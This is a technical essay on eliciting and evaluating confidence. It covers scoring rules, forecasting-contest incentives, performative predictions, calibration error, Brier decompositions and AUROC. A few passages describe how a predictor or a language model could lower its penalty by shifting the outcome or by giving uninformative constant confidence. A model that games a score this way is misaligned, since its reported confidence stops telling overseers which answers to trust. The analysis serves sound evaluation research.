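Economists designed the *binarized scoring rule* to remove this motive by paying people in chances of winning a fixed prize. If someone reports a probability q that an urn is red, their chance of winning is 1 − (1 − q)² if it is red and 1 − q² if it is blue. Their overall chance of winning is 1 minus the expected Brier score, so anyone who simply wants the prize should report honestly, however much they dislike risk.

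Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule with a prize of $8. They told students the chance that a randomly selected urn was red, such as eight in ten, and then asked them to state it. About 60 students took part in each version, over ten rounds. All of them heard that accurate reports would give them the best chance of winning, but they received different details about the payment.

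| Details of the payment | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Students misreported most often when the screen showed them the incentives that should have made them honest, and their false reports tended to move toward 50%. If the true chance that the urn is red is 80%, reporting 70% instead raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue and lowers it from 96% to 91% if it is red. The overall chance of winning falls only from 84% to 83%, so the student gives up little for what looks like good insurance. But students who disliked risk were no more likely than others to misreport.

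In another version, students weren't told their chances of winning at the start but learned them from feedback after each round. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Danz and colleagues also offered 162 people the same pairs of winning chances without asking about their beliefs, and most didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance.

The distortion can change a study's conclusions. When the researchers repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, men gave themselves a higher chance of winning than equally able women did. The gap was 15 percentage points when participants didn't see the payment numbers, but 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero when they did.

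Later studies differ on how general the problem is. In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull toward the center. But in Healy and Kagel's own experiment with the binarized rule, subjects very rarely misreported on easy questions. When Healy and Kagel repeated the original design, the results depended on the screen interface. They attribute false reports on hard questions to confusion and mistakes. Most of their subjects told the truth even under a payment rule that didn't reward it.

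Incentives can still help when a good answer takes effort. In *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024) found that paying for performance reduced the upward bias in people's inflation forecasts by 3.4 percentage points and the disagreement among them by a third. The urn experiment mainly measures how incentives can distort answers, because repeating a number already on the screen takes no effort.

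Danz and colleagues suggest asking coarser questions, such as which outcome is most likely or whether its probability is above 30%. Neither requires an exact probability, but the second still requires comparing a belief with a fixed number, so correct ordering alone isn't enough to answer it. Hedging can also change the order of reports. If one person believes 0.8 but reports 0.7, and another believes and reports 0.75, the person with the higher belief gives the lower report. The evidence is also about people. Training a network on the Brier score lowers the average penalty directly, with no prize to protect by hedging.

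### A prize for first place

A forecasting contest usually gives its prize to whoever has the best score, so a forecaster who wants to win has to beat the others rather than score well on average. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports anything above 90%, she wins whenever the event happens, which raises her estimated chance of winning to 80%.

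Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about both their score and their rank against competitors. They found that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. Well-calibrated forecasters will then look overconfident, though someone who understands their incentives can adjust for this.

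The winner of a 2017 basketball contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, openly used such a strategy. According to Witkowski and colleagues, he modelled each team's chances and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Titles can distort forecasts in the same way as money. Good Judgment Open gives "superforecaster" status to the top 2% of forecasters with more than 100 predictions, and *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that aiming for the top 2% is different from aiming to be as accurate as possible. The distortion is greater with fewer questions, because luck then has more influence on the ranking.

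Witkowski and colleagues prove that no fixed method of picking the winner from the forecasts and outcomes can make honesty strictly best. Such a method has only finitely many possible results, but a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must do equally well.

Their solution is a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. With two forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better, each one's chance is one half plus half the difference between their score and the other's. In the example, the forecaster who believes 0.8 would expect a 50.5% chance of winning if she reported 0.8 and a 49.4% chance if she reported 0.95. Honest reporting is now best, but only by about one percentage point, and luck largely decides who wins when there is a single event. For many independent events, the organizers can hold one lottery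 per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The chance of selecting the most accurate forecaster then approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

Rank prizes can also put a forecaster's reports in the wrong order, so they are no reason to require only correct ordering. Her best exaggeration depends on what her rival reports. She might report 0.95 for an event she gives a chance of 0.8, to get past a rival at 0.9, but honestly report 0.85 for another event because her rival is at 0.7. The event she thinks is less likely then gets the higher number. The prize causes this problem, and the organizers can change it.

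### Forecasts that change the event

All the calculations so far treat the true probability as fixed while the forecaster chooses a report. McCarthy's 1956 paper states this assumption explicitly, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes. The assumption fails if people respond to the forecast in ways that change the probability. For example, a newspaper that predicts a bank run may frighten customers into withdrawing their money.

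In this setting, a forecast is honest if it is still correct after it is published. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.7 if the newspaper prints 0.7, and rises by 0.025 for every 0.1 added to the printed figure. The only honest forecast is then 0.7, with an expected Brier score of 0.21. But if the newspaper prints 0.8, the chance rises to 0.725 and the expected score improves to 0.205.

A proper score can reward a slightly false forecast when the forecaster can influence the event. The expected Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the event's true chance, p, plus the event's uncertainty, p(1 − p). A forecast can't lower that uncertainty unless it changes p. Suppose the chance is 0.7 if the forecaster publishes 0.7, but rises to 0.725 if the forecaster publishes 0.8. Publishing 0.8 adds an error of 0.006 but lowers the uncertainty from 0.210 to 0.199, so the expected penalty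 falls. A classifier has a similar incentive if it can lower its penalty by choosing an answer that is almost certainly wrong, and a related problem can arise when a language model's reward depends on both its answer and its stated confidence.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that when forecasts influence outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score is usually not honest. For every strictly proper rule, there are cases where only one forecast is honest and another has a better expected score. If the influence of forecasts on outcomes varies smoothly and at random, the best forecast is almost never honest. In simulations with the Brier score, five possible outcomes and 948 random patterns of influence, the average distance between the best forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

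When a forecast influences a yes-or-no event and that influence has a known limit, a suitable proper rule can bring the report with the best expected score as close to honest as the designer likes. To do so, the rule must penalize the same error far more heavily in some parts of the probability scale than in others. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper rule can bring the report arbitrarily close to honest when there are three or more outcomes.

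Sometimes there are several honest forecasts. In one version of the bank run example, a forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would become the true probability if published. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the score gives an honest forecaster no reason to prefer the one that would probably save the bank.

Asking only for the right order doesn't solve the problem either. The newspaper does best by printing 0.8 for a bank run, even though the chance of a run is 0.725 once that forecast is printed. If it also forecasts rain, which it can't influence, it does best by printing the true chance, say 0.75. The bank run then gets a higher number than rain, although it is less likely.

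Separating the forecast from its influence on the outcome helps. Oesterheld and colleagues describe training methods that hold the outcome probabilities fixed while improving the forecast, then update those probabilities and repeat. Under suitable conditions, the forecasts settle at an honest value because no step rewards changing the event. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, instead adds audits and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation. A model trained on answers that people have already marked right or wrong avoids the problem during training, because its confidence can't change the marks. The problem can return in use if people check and correct low-confidence answers, then score the model's confidence against the corrected versions.

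## How does calibration differ from a good proper score?

Calibration is a condition on groups of answers with equal confidence, not on single inputs. A reporter can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still far from truthful, as the base-rate reporter is.

A calibrated reporter can even rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose a *jumbled* reporter says 0.60 for the easiest and hardest kinds of question, where the model's success probabilities are 0.95 and 0.25, and 0.70 for the two kinds in between, where they are 0.80 and 0.60. The success probabilities average 0.60 in the first pair and 0.70 in the second, so this reporter is perfectly calibrated. Yet it reports less confidence in answers that are right 95% of the time than in answers that are right 60% of the time.

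Calibration does put whole groups in the right order, because each group's accuracy equals its confidence. The errors are inside the groups.

### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Collect all the cases that share a confidence c, and let w be their share of all cases and a their accuracy. If A is the accuracy over all cases, then

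Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = the sum over groups of w · (c − a)²

resolution = the sum over groups of w · (a − A)²

uncertainty = A(1 − A)

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Despite the name, lower is better, and a calibrated reporter has a reliability of zero. Resolution is higher when the reporter's groups differ more in accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. In the running example, it is 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.2275, for every reporter.

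| Reporter | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0 | 0.069 | 0.228 | 0.159 |
| Jumbled | 0 | 0.003 | 0.228 | 0.225 |
| Base-rate | 0 | 0 | 0.228 | 0.228 |
| Overconfident | 0.144 | 0.069 | 0.228 | 0.303 |

A calibration test uses only the first column, where three of the four reporters are perfect. The Brier score separates them because it also depends on resolution.

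The overconfident reporter has the same resolution as the truthful one because both sort the questions into the same four groups, and resolution doesn't depend on the numbers attached to the groups, or even on their order. A reporter who gave 0.25 to the easiest group and 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 to progressively harder groups would also have a resolution of 0.069. The reversal would affect only reliability, which would be 0.265. High resolution therefore means that confidence separates good answers from bad ones, but not that the better answers get higher confidence.

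In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert derives the three parts by comparing scores. Replacing each of the overconfident reporter's confidences with the accuracy of its group produces the truthful reporter's numbers and lowers the Brier score from 0.303 to 0.159. This drop of 0.144 is the reliability. Someone who always states the base rate scores 0.228, and the difference between that and the corrected score of 0.159 is the resolution.

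The same subtraction works for every proper score, as Bröcker proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008). Under the log score, for example, the overconfident reporter has a reliability of 0.503, a resolution of 0.164 and an uncertainty of 0.647, for a total of 0.987. Its exaggeration adds about three times as much to the score as its sorting subtracts, compared with twice as much under the Brier score.

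### Differences hidden by equal confidence

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, describe a classifier that gives a group of people a 0.6 risk of cancer. If 60% of them have cancer, the classifier is calibrated for that group. But it could be that everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do, in which case the 0.6 estimate is off by 0.4 for both halves.

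Kull and Flach, in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, call the cost of such differences *grouping loss*. For the Brier score, it is the average variance of the success probability among cases with equal confidence. In the cancer example it is 0.16, since each half is 0.4 away from the group's average. Grouping loss gives another way to split the score:

Brier score = reliability + grouping loss + irreducible loss

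The irreducible loss, the penalty that remains under truthful confidence, is 0.159 in the running example. Grouping loss is 0.069 for the base-rate reporter and 0.066 for the jumbled reporter. It is zero for the truthful and overconfident reporters, because they give each kind of question a different confidence. Resolution and grouping loss always sum to the variance of the success probability over all cases, here 0.069, so a reporter with lower resolution has a grouping loss that is higher by the same amount.

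Resolution is easy to estimate from a list of confidences and outcomes. Grouping loss is harder to estimate because it depends on the true success probability of each case, which nobody observes. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound. They take cases with similar confidence, divide them into regions according to their other features, and compare the regions' success rates. If a group with confidence 0.7 splits into equal halves with success rates of 0.6 and 0.8, its grouping loss is at least 0.01. It may be more, since success probabilities can also vary within each half. With this method, they found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

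### Measuring calibration with bins

Most networks produce a continuous range of confidences, so hardly any two cases share exactly the same one. The expected calibration error (ECE) gets around this by grouping similar values. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

1. Sort the test answers into bins by confidence, typically ten bins of equal width.
2. Work out the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin.
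3. Take the absolute difference between the two.
4. Average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.

With ten bins, the overconfident reporter's 0.90 falls into the bin that ends at 0.9, and its other three values fall into the top bin. The average confidence in the top bin is 0.97 and the accuracy is 0.78, a gap of 0.19 for three quarters of the answers. The gap for the remaining quarter is 0.65. The ECE is therefore 0.30.

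ECE is not a strictly proper score, because truthful confidence is only one of many ways to reach its minimum. With unlimited questions, the truthful, jumbled and base-rate reporters would all have an ECE of zero. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy can reach zero by reporting it as the confidence for every question, without looking at the questions.

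On a finite test, truthful confidence can have a higher ECE than a constant. Suppose each reporter answers 100 questions, 25 of each kind. The truthful reporter's ECE would average about 0.06, and the base-rate reporter's about 0.03. Both figures come from chance, since neither reporter has any true calibration error. The truthful reporter's is higher because its answers are split into four bins of 25, and accuracy typically strays further from its expected value in a bin of 25 than in one of 100. With one answer per bin, ECE becomes the average absolute difference between confidence and outcome, an improper score that rewards reports of 0 and 1.

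Gruber and Buettner (2022) analysed this bias in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* and confirmed it in simulations. The estimated ECE falls as the test set grows, and fastest for models that are already well calibrated. Results from small test sets can therefore be misleading about how much recalibration has improved a model. ECE also ignores every class except the predicted one, but a doctor may need to act on a small probability of an aggressive cancer even when another diagnosis is most likely.

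The ECE also depends on the number of bins. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) regroups 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. Placing each forecast at the middle of its original ten-point range gives an ECE of about 0.05 with either ten or five bins, and about 0.03 with two. Below 50%, the forecasts were too low in some ranges and too high in others, and these errors partly cancel in a wide bin.

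A wide bin can also hide a mistake in the order. Suppose a reporter swaps its confidences for the two easiest kinds of question, giving 0.80 where the success probability is 0.95 and 0.95 where it is 0.80, but reports the true probabilities for the other two kinds. Its ECE is 0.075 with ten bins and zero with two.

### A constant that beats the usual repairs

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried the constant report on a widely used vision transformer that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 images, then used that number as its confidence for each of 40,000 others. The network's predictions didn't change, so its accuracy stayed at 85%.

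| Confidence | ECE | Brier score, all classes | Log score, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.094 | 0.227 | 0.654 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.568 |
| Constant | 0.002 | 0.275 | 1.447 |

Giving every prediction the same 85% confidence is more than ten times better by ECE than temperature scaling, a standard way to correct confidence estimates, but it ranks last on both proper scores. It scores badly partly because Chidambaram and Ge had to spread the remaining 15% of the probability evenly over the other 999 classes to calculate the scores, which discarded the network's information about its second choices. Even without that loss, the constant confidence would be useless for deciding which predictions to check, because it is the same for all of them.

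They also list influential calibration papers that report only accuracy and calibration errors, which together can't detect this trick. They don't dispute the papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed, but they recommend reporting a proper score alongside any calibration error.

### Three confidence signals in language models

For a less artificial example, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares three signals of a language model's confidence. For *verbal confidence*, the model chooses one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", each standing for a fixed probability. *Sampling agreement* measures how much ten sampled answers to the same question agree. The *probe* is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity before the model begins to answer. Ghosh and colleagues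 trained it to predict whether the sampled answers would disagree, not whether the answer would be right.

The experiments used five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and six sets of questions. Three sets contained factual questions, and three contained math problems ranging from school arithmetic to competition-style questions. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set had 500 questions, of which 100 were for the final test.

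Ghosh and colleagues had predicted that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated signal and verbal confidence the worst. Instead, the ECEs were 0.036 for verbal confidence, 0.043 for sampling agreement and 0.037 for the probe. The largest difference was 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.016 to 0.027, so the test couldn't distinguish them.

These pooled figures come from different sets of questions. The verbal figure covers 1,166 test questions from 12 combinations, while the figure for sampling agreement covers 2,451 from 29. For a fairer comparison, Ghosh and colleagues used the 842 questions, from ten combinations, for which they had all three signals. The models answered 28% of these correctly.

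| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Sampling agreement has the worst ECE but the best Brier score. Compared with verbal confidence, its reliability is 0.006 worse, but its resolution is twice as high, a gain of 0.032. The probe's ECE is clearly worse than verbal confidence's with 15 bins but almost the same with ten. On 842 questions in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated signal could have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance, so the probe and verbal confidence are both hard to distinguish from a perfectly calibrated signal.

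The three parts don't add up exactly to the Brier scores. For verbal confidence they give 0.172 instead of 0.171, because Murphy's formula assumes that all the cases in a bin have the same confidence, and they usually don't. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, analyzed 4,928 forecasts of Pacific sea temperatures and found that with very few bins, the sum of the three parts exceeded the true score by up to 25%. They derived two more terms, for the variation within bins, that remove the discrepancy.

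Verbal confidence had a low ECE for much the same reason as the base-rate reporter. Ghosh and colleagues had recalibrated it within each combination of model and question set, and in nine of the ten combinations the recalibrated confidence never rose above 0.5. Recalibrating a signal that carries little information puts every confidence value close to the average accuracy.

Some of verbal confidence's resolution may also come only from the difference between easy and hard question sets. Murphy's formula compares each group's accuracy with the overall accuracy, so a signal that just repeated each set's average would still have some resolution. Siegert warns that an overall average is often too weak a benchmark. In his forecasts of European summer temperatures, which had a clear trend, using a benchmark based on the previous summer cut the measured resolution from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees. Sampling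 agreement may therefore have more than twice the resolution of verbal confidence within a single question set.

The models were small and from one family, so the ratio could differ for larger ones. Sampling agreement also costs about ten times as much to run. But anyone who chose among these signals by ECE on the matched questions would pick verbal confidence, which has the worst Brier score of the three.

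## What does the ordering condition ask, and how is it measured?

The ordering condition concerns only which answers get more confidence than others. Mucsányi and colleagues state it for any two inputs:

if p(x₁) > p(x₂), then c(x₁) > c(x₂)

Under the ordering condition, an answer with a success probability of 0.80 must have a higher confidence than one with 0.60, but the two confidences can be 0.97 and 0.95, or 0.02 and 0.01. If two answers have the same success probability, the condition allows any confidence for either.

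### The right order contains the probabilities

If the confidence c(x) meets the ordering condition, then the success probability p(x) is a non-decreasing function g of that confidence, so p(x) = g(c(x)) for every input x.

1. Take two inputs with the same confidence. If one had a higher success probability, it would also need a higher confidence, which it doesn't have. Their success probabilities are therefore equal, and each confidence value belongs to exactly one success probability, which we can call g(c).
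2. Take two inputs with different confidences. If the one with more confidence had the lower success probability, the pair would break the condition. So g never falls as confidence rises.

The converse also holds. If a non-decreasing g exists, an input with a higher success probability than another must also have higher confidence. The ordering condition therefore holds exactly when such a g exists.

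For the overconfident reporter, g maps 0.99 to 0.95, 0.97 to 0.80, 0.95 to 0.60 and 0.90 to 0.25. Anyone who knows g can recover the truthful reporter's numbers exactly. The overconfident reporter's grouping loss is zero because its numbers, though on the wrong scale, keep all the information about which questions are safer.

The confidences don't have to lie between 0 and 1. Labels of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four kinds of question would work just as well. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, counts this as an advantage of judging forecasts by their order, because it allows comparisons between algorithms whose outputs aren't probabilities. However, these comparisons don't measure calibration.

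A neural network can meet the ordering condition without putting its confidence estimates on the right scale, but it needs as much information about the inputs as it would to output true probabilities. The condition covers every pair of inputs, even those whose success probabilities differ by a thousandth. When every success probability is 0 or 1, as it can be for factual questions, every right answer must get more confidence than every wrong one.

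### Is it calibration up to a change of scale?

Mucsányi and colleagues also remark that the ordering condition is almost the same as the calibration condition, up to a monotonic transformation. This claim holds in one direction. Applying g to the overconfident reporter's badly calibrated estimates makes them perfectly calibrated.

Rescaling cannot always make a calibrated reporter correctly ordered. The base-rate reporter is calibrated, but it gives every question 0.65, and a function can turn 0.65 into only one number, so no rescaling will separate the easy questions from the hard ones. The jumbled reporter gives the easiest and hardest kinds the same confidence, so rescaling cannot separate those two kinds either.

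The remark is correct if "calibration" means truthful confidence, which is a stricter requirement. Calibration and correct order together guarantee truthfulness. If the order is correct, all inputs with confidence c have the same success probability, g(c). If confidence is also calibrated, their average success probability is c. So g(c) = c, and the confidence on every input equals its success probability.

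### Counting pairs

Success probabilities can't be observed directly, so tests of the ordering use whether each answer was right or wrong. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose the model in the running example answers 100 questions of each kind. On average it gets 95, 80, 60 and 25 of them right, for a total of 260 right answers and 140 wrong ones. These form 36,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The truthful reporter gives the right answer higher confidence in 26,525 of these pairs and lower confidence in 3,525. The other 6,350 are ties between answers to the same kind of question. Counting each tie as half gives 29,700 out of 36,400, an AUROC of 0.816.

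| Reporter | Calibrated | Correctly ordered | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | yes | yes | 0.816 | 0.159 |
| Overconfident | no | yes | 0.816 | 0.303 |
| Jumbled | yes | no | 0.555 | 0.225 |
| Base-rate | yes | no | 0.500 | 0.228 |

The overconfident reporter has the same AUROC as the truthful one because AUROC depends only on the order. Correcting its scale would nearly halve its Brier score but leave its AUROC unchanged. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) similarly says that, for forecasts of when the monsoon will begin, better resolution generally raises the AUROC but better calibration alone does not.

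The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For every possible confidence cutoff, the curve plots the share of right answers above the cutoff against the share of wrong answers above it. With the truthful reporter, a cutoff that accepts only the easiest kind of question includes 37% of the right answers and 4% of the wrong ones. Accepting the two easiest kinds includes 67% and 18%. The area under the curve equals the share of pairs in the right order.

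A similar measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the accuracy of the accepted answers against the share of right answers accepted. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend AUROC instead, because it is always 0.5 for a random order. The area under the precision-recall curve for a random order equals the model's accuracy, so if 99% of answers are right, even random confidence scores 0.99, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

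They also write that a perfect ordering has an AUROC of 1. That is true if "perfect" means that every right answer gets more confidence than every wrong one, but the truthful reporter meets the ordering condition with an AUROC of only 0.816. This reporter sees only the kind of question, so it can't identify lucky right answers to hard questions or slips on easy ones.

The highest possible AUROC therefore depends on how much the success probabilities differ. A second model could also be right 65% of the time but have success probabilities of 0.70, 0.66, 0.64 and 0.60 on the four kinds. Its truthful reporter would have an AUROC of 0.544, lower than the jumbled reporter's 0.555 on the first model. It makes sense to use AUROC to compare reporters on the same answers, but a difference in AUROC between two models or two sets of questions may have nothing to do with how well the answers are ordered.

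### Why the success probability gives the best order

Suppose two inputs have success probabilities of 0.80 and 0.60. The pair counts toward AUROC only if one answer is right and the other wrong. The chance that only the first is right is 0.80 × 0.40, or 0.32, and the chance that only the second is right is 0.60 × 0.20, or 0.12, so giving the first more confidence is more likely to rank the pair correctly.

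For any two inputs, the difference between these chances is

p(x₁)(1 − p(x₂)) − p(x₂)(1 − p(x₁)) = p(x₁) − p(x₂)

so the input with the higher success probability should always come first. Sorting by p(x) satisfies all the pairs at once, and so does sorting by any increasing function of p(x), since it produces the same order.

*Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (Agarwal, 2018) gives an exact formula for the *ranking regret*, the amount by which an AUROC falls short of the best possible. For two inputs drawn at random, the penalty is the difference between their success probabilities if their confidences are in the wrong order, half that difference if the confidences are tied, and zero otherwise. The regret is the average penalty divided by 2A(1 − A), where A is the model's overall accuracy.

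Swapping the two easiest kinds in the running example, whose success probabilities are 0.15 apart, lowers the AUROC from 0.816 to 0.775. Swapping the two hardest, which are 0.35 apart, lowers it to 0.720.

*The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks* (Blanche, Kattan and Gerds, 2018) includes a proof, adapted from earlier work, that gives a stronger result. Sorting by success probability makes the curve as high as possible at every point, as well as giving it the largest area. Suppose a user will accept a tenth of the wrong answers and wants as many right ones as possible. The user should start with the inputs that offer the most right answers per wrong one. That ratio is p/(1 − p), which rises with p, so the best policy is again to accept answers in order of success probability. The argument is an application of the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistics and works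 for any share of wrong answers.

### A good proper score brings a good order

Truthful confidence has the best order, so nearly truthful confidence should have nearly the best order. Agarwal shows how close it comes when the score is *strongly proper*, meaning that reporting q instead of the true probability p adds at least a fixed multiple of (q − p)² to the expected penalty. The multiple is 1 for the Brier score and 2 for the log score.

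The argument starts from a pair of inputs in the wrong order. To reverse or tie two success probabilities that are 0.2 apart, a reporter's errors on the two inputs must add up to at least 0.2. The charge for a misordered pair is therefore never more than the sum of the two errors. Averaging over all pairs shows that the ranking regret is at most the average size of the error, divided by A(1 − A). The average error is never more than the square root of the average squared error, and for the Brier score the average squared error is the amount by which the score exceeds the truthful reporter's. Calling that excess the Brier regret,

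ranking regret ≤ √(Brier regret) / (A(1 − A))

For the log score, the bound has half the log regret under the square root.

The bound guarantees that the ranking regret shrinks to zero along with the Brier regret, but it can be very loose. Suppose a reporter gives 0.875 to each of the two easiest kinds of question and is truthful about the others. Its Brier regret is 0.0028, so the bound allows its AUROC to be up to 0.23 below the best, but the actual shortfall is 0.021. The bound guarantees an AUROC within 0.05 of the best only if the Brier regret is below 0.00013.

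The guarantee is also weaker for very accurate models. At 99% accuracy, the same Brier regret allows about 23 times as much ranking regret as at 65%, because wrong answers are rare and misordering them hardly affects the Brier score. Agarwal proves a tighter bound when few inputs have nearly the same success probability. The exponent on the Brier regret then rises from one half toward two thirds.

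But a perfect ordering does not guarantee a good score. A reporter who says 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 for the four kinds of question has a ranking regret of zero and a Brier score of 0.61, far worse than the base-rate reporter's 0.228. Under the log score, the penalty for a perfectly ordered reporter can be arbitrarily large.

Because of this asymmetry, someone who wants only the correct order still has a reason to train on a proper score. Agarwal notes that logistic regression often ranks well even though it minimizes the log score one case at a time, without comparing cases. But the bound is informative only near the optimum. When two reporters are both poor, the one with the better Brier score may order cases worse, as with the base-rate and overconfident reporters.

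### Pairs that no user cares about

AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of one right and one wrong answer, wherever the two rank. But many users have one cutoff and care only about which answers fall on each side of it.

Suppose one reporter swaps the two hardest kinds of question, and another reverses the order of the three easiest but correctly puts the hardest last.

| Reporter | AUROC | Accuracy after discarding the least confident quarter | Accuracy of the most confident quarter |
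|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the two hardest kinds | 0.720 | 67% | 95% |
| Reverses the three easiest kinds | 0.624 | 78% | 60% |

The second reporter is better for discarding the worst quarter of the answers, despite its lower AUROC, and the first is better for keeping only the best quarter.

In a case like this the two curves cross, which seems to be common. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, cites a comparison of several classifiers on ten data sets. On nine of them, no classifier had the highest curve throughout. He expects crossings especially when researchers improve a classifier in small steps, because the curves they compare are then nearly identical.

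One remedy is to measure the area only over the range of cutoffs that someone might use, and statisticians have defined several such partial areas. A user who already knows the cutoff can measure the accuracy at that cutoff, and a risk-coverage curve shows the accuracy at every cutoff. The objection is serious in practice, where every order is imperfect. It doesn't affect the ordering condition itself, because an order that meets the condition has the highest curve at every cutoff.

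### Does AUROC change the costs from one model to the next?

Hand's deeper objection concerns the costs of different mistakes. Someone who acts on a rain forecast can prepare for rain on a dry day or be caught unprepared on a wet one. Each ratio between the costs of these mistakes has its own best cutoff, the chance of rain above which the person should prepare. If needless preparation costs four times as much as being caught unprepared, the cutoff is 0.8. If the two mistakes cost the same, it is 0.5.

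When nobody knows the costs in advance, a natural way to judge a forecaster is to average the user's loss over plausible cost ratios, using the best cutoff for each. Hand proved that AUROC amounts to such an average, but with weights that depend on the forecaster's own forecasts. For a calibrated forecaster, the weight on each cutoff is the share of days on which the forecaster gives that probability.

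Ann and Ben, the calibrated rain forecasters from an earlier example, show the effect. It rains on half of all days. Ann knows the outcome on three days in ten and says 0.5 on the rest, while Ben always says 0.8 or 0.2. The table gives the average daily loss for someone who uses each forecaster's reports as well as possible. The losses from the two kinds of mistake are scaled to add up to 2.

| Costs of the two mistakes | Loss with Ann | Loss with Ben |
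|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| One costs four times the other | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Average with the weights implied by AUROC | 0.245 | 0.20 |

Ann says 0.5 on 70% of days, so 70% of her weight is on equal costs, where she does badly. The rest is on extreme costs, where a user loses nothing with either forecaster. All of Ben's weight is on costs of four to one, where Ann would do better than he does. Because it rains on half of all days, the last row is 1 minus the AUROC, which is 0.755 for Ann and 0.80 for Ben. The two AUROCs describe users with different costs. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights.

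Hand proposed the *H measure*, which uses the same weights for every classifier and gives the most weight to cases where the two kinds of error have roughly equal costs. Judged by a user's own costs, neither forecaster is always better, but Ben scores higher on H, 0.41 to 0.30, as he does on AUROC. Hand gives three other examples, one with real data, to show that H and AUROC can disagree.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the trouble comes from assuming the best cutoff for every cost ratio. Users often don't know the best cutoff, and one that was best on earlier data may not be best on new data. They instead pick a case at random, use its score as the cutoff, and average the loss over all cost shares equally. With this procedure, and again with costs that add up to 2, the expected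 loss is

2A(1 − A)(1 − AUROC) + (A² + (1 − A)²)/2

Only the AUROC in this formula depends on the scores, so for the same set of answers, a higher AUROC always means a lower expected loss, and the weights are the same for every reporter. They add that Hand's default weights are at least as arbitrary as equal weights.

The reply justifies AUROC as a measure of average loss, but only for a user who sets the cutoff without regard to costs. Someone who knows the costs and adjusts the cutoff to them still has reason to prefer a measure with fixed weights. Both sides agree, as Flach and colleagues point out, that Hand's criticism doesn't apply to AUROC when it is read simply as the chance that a pair is in the right order, which is all that a test of the order needs.

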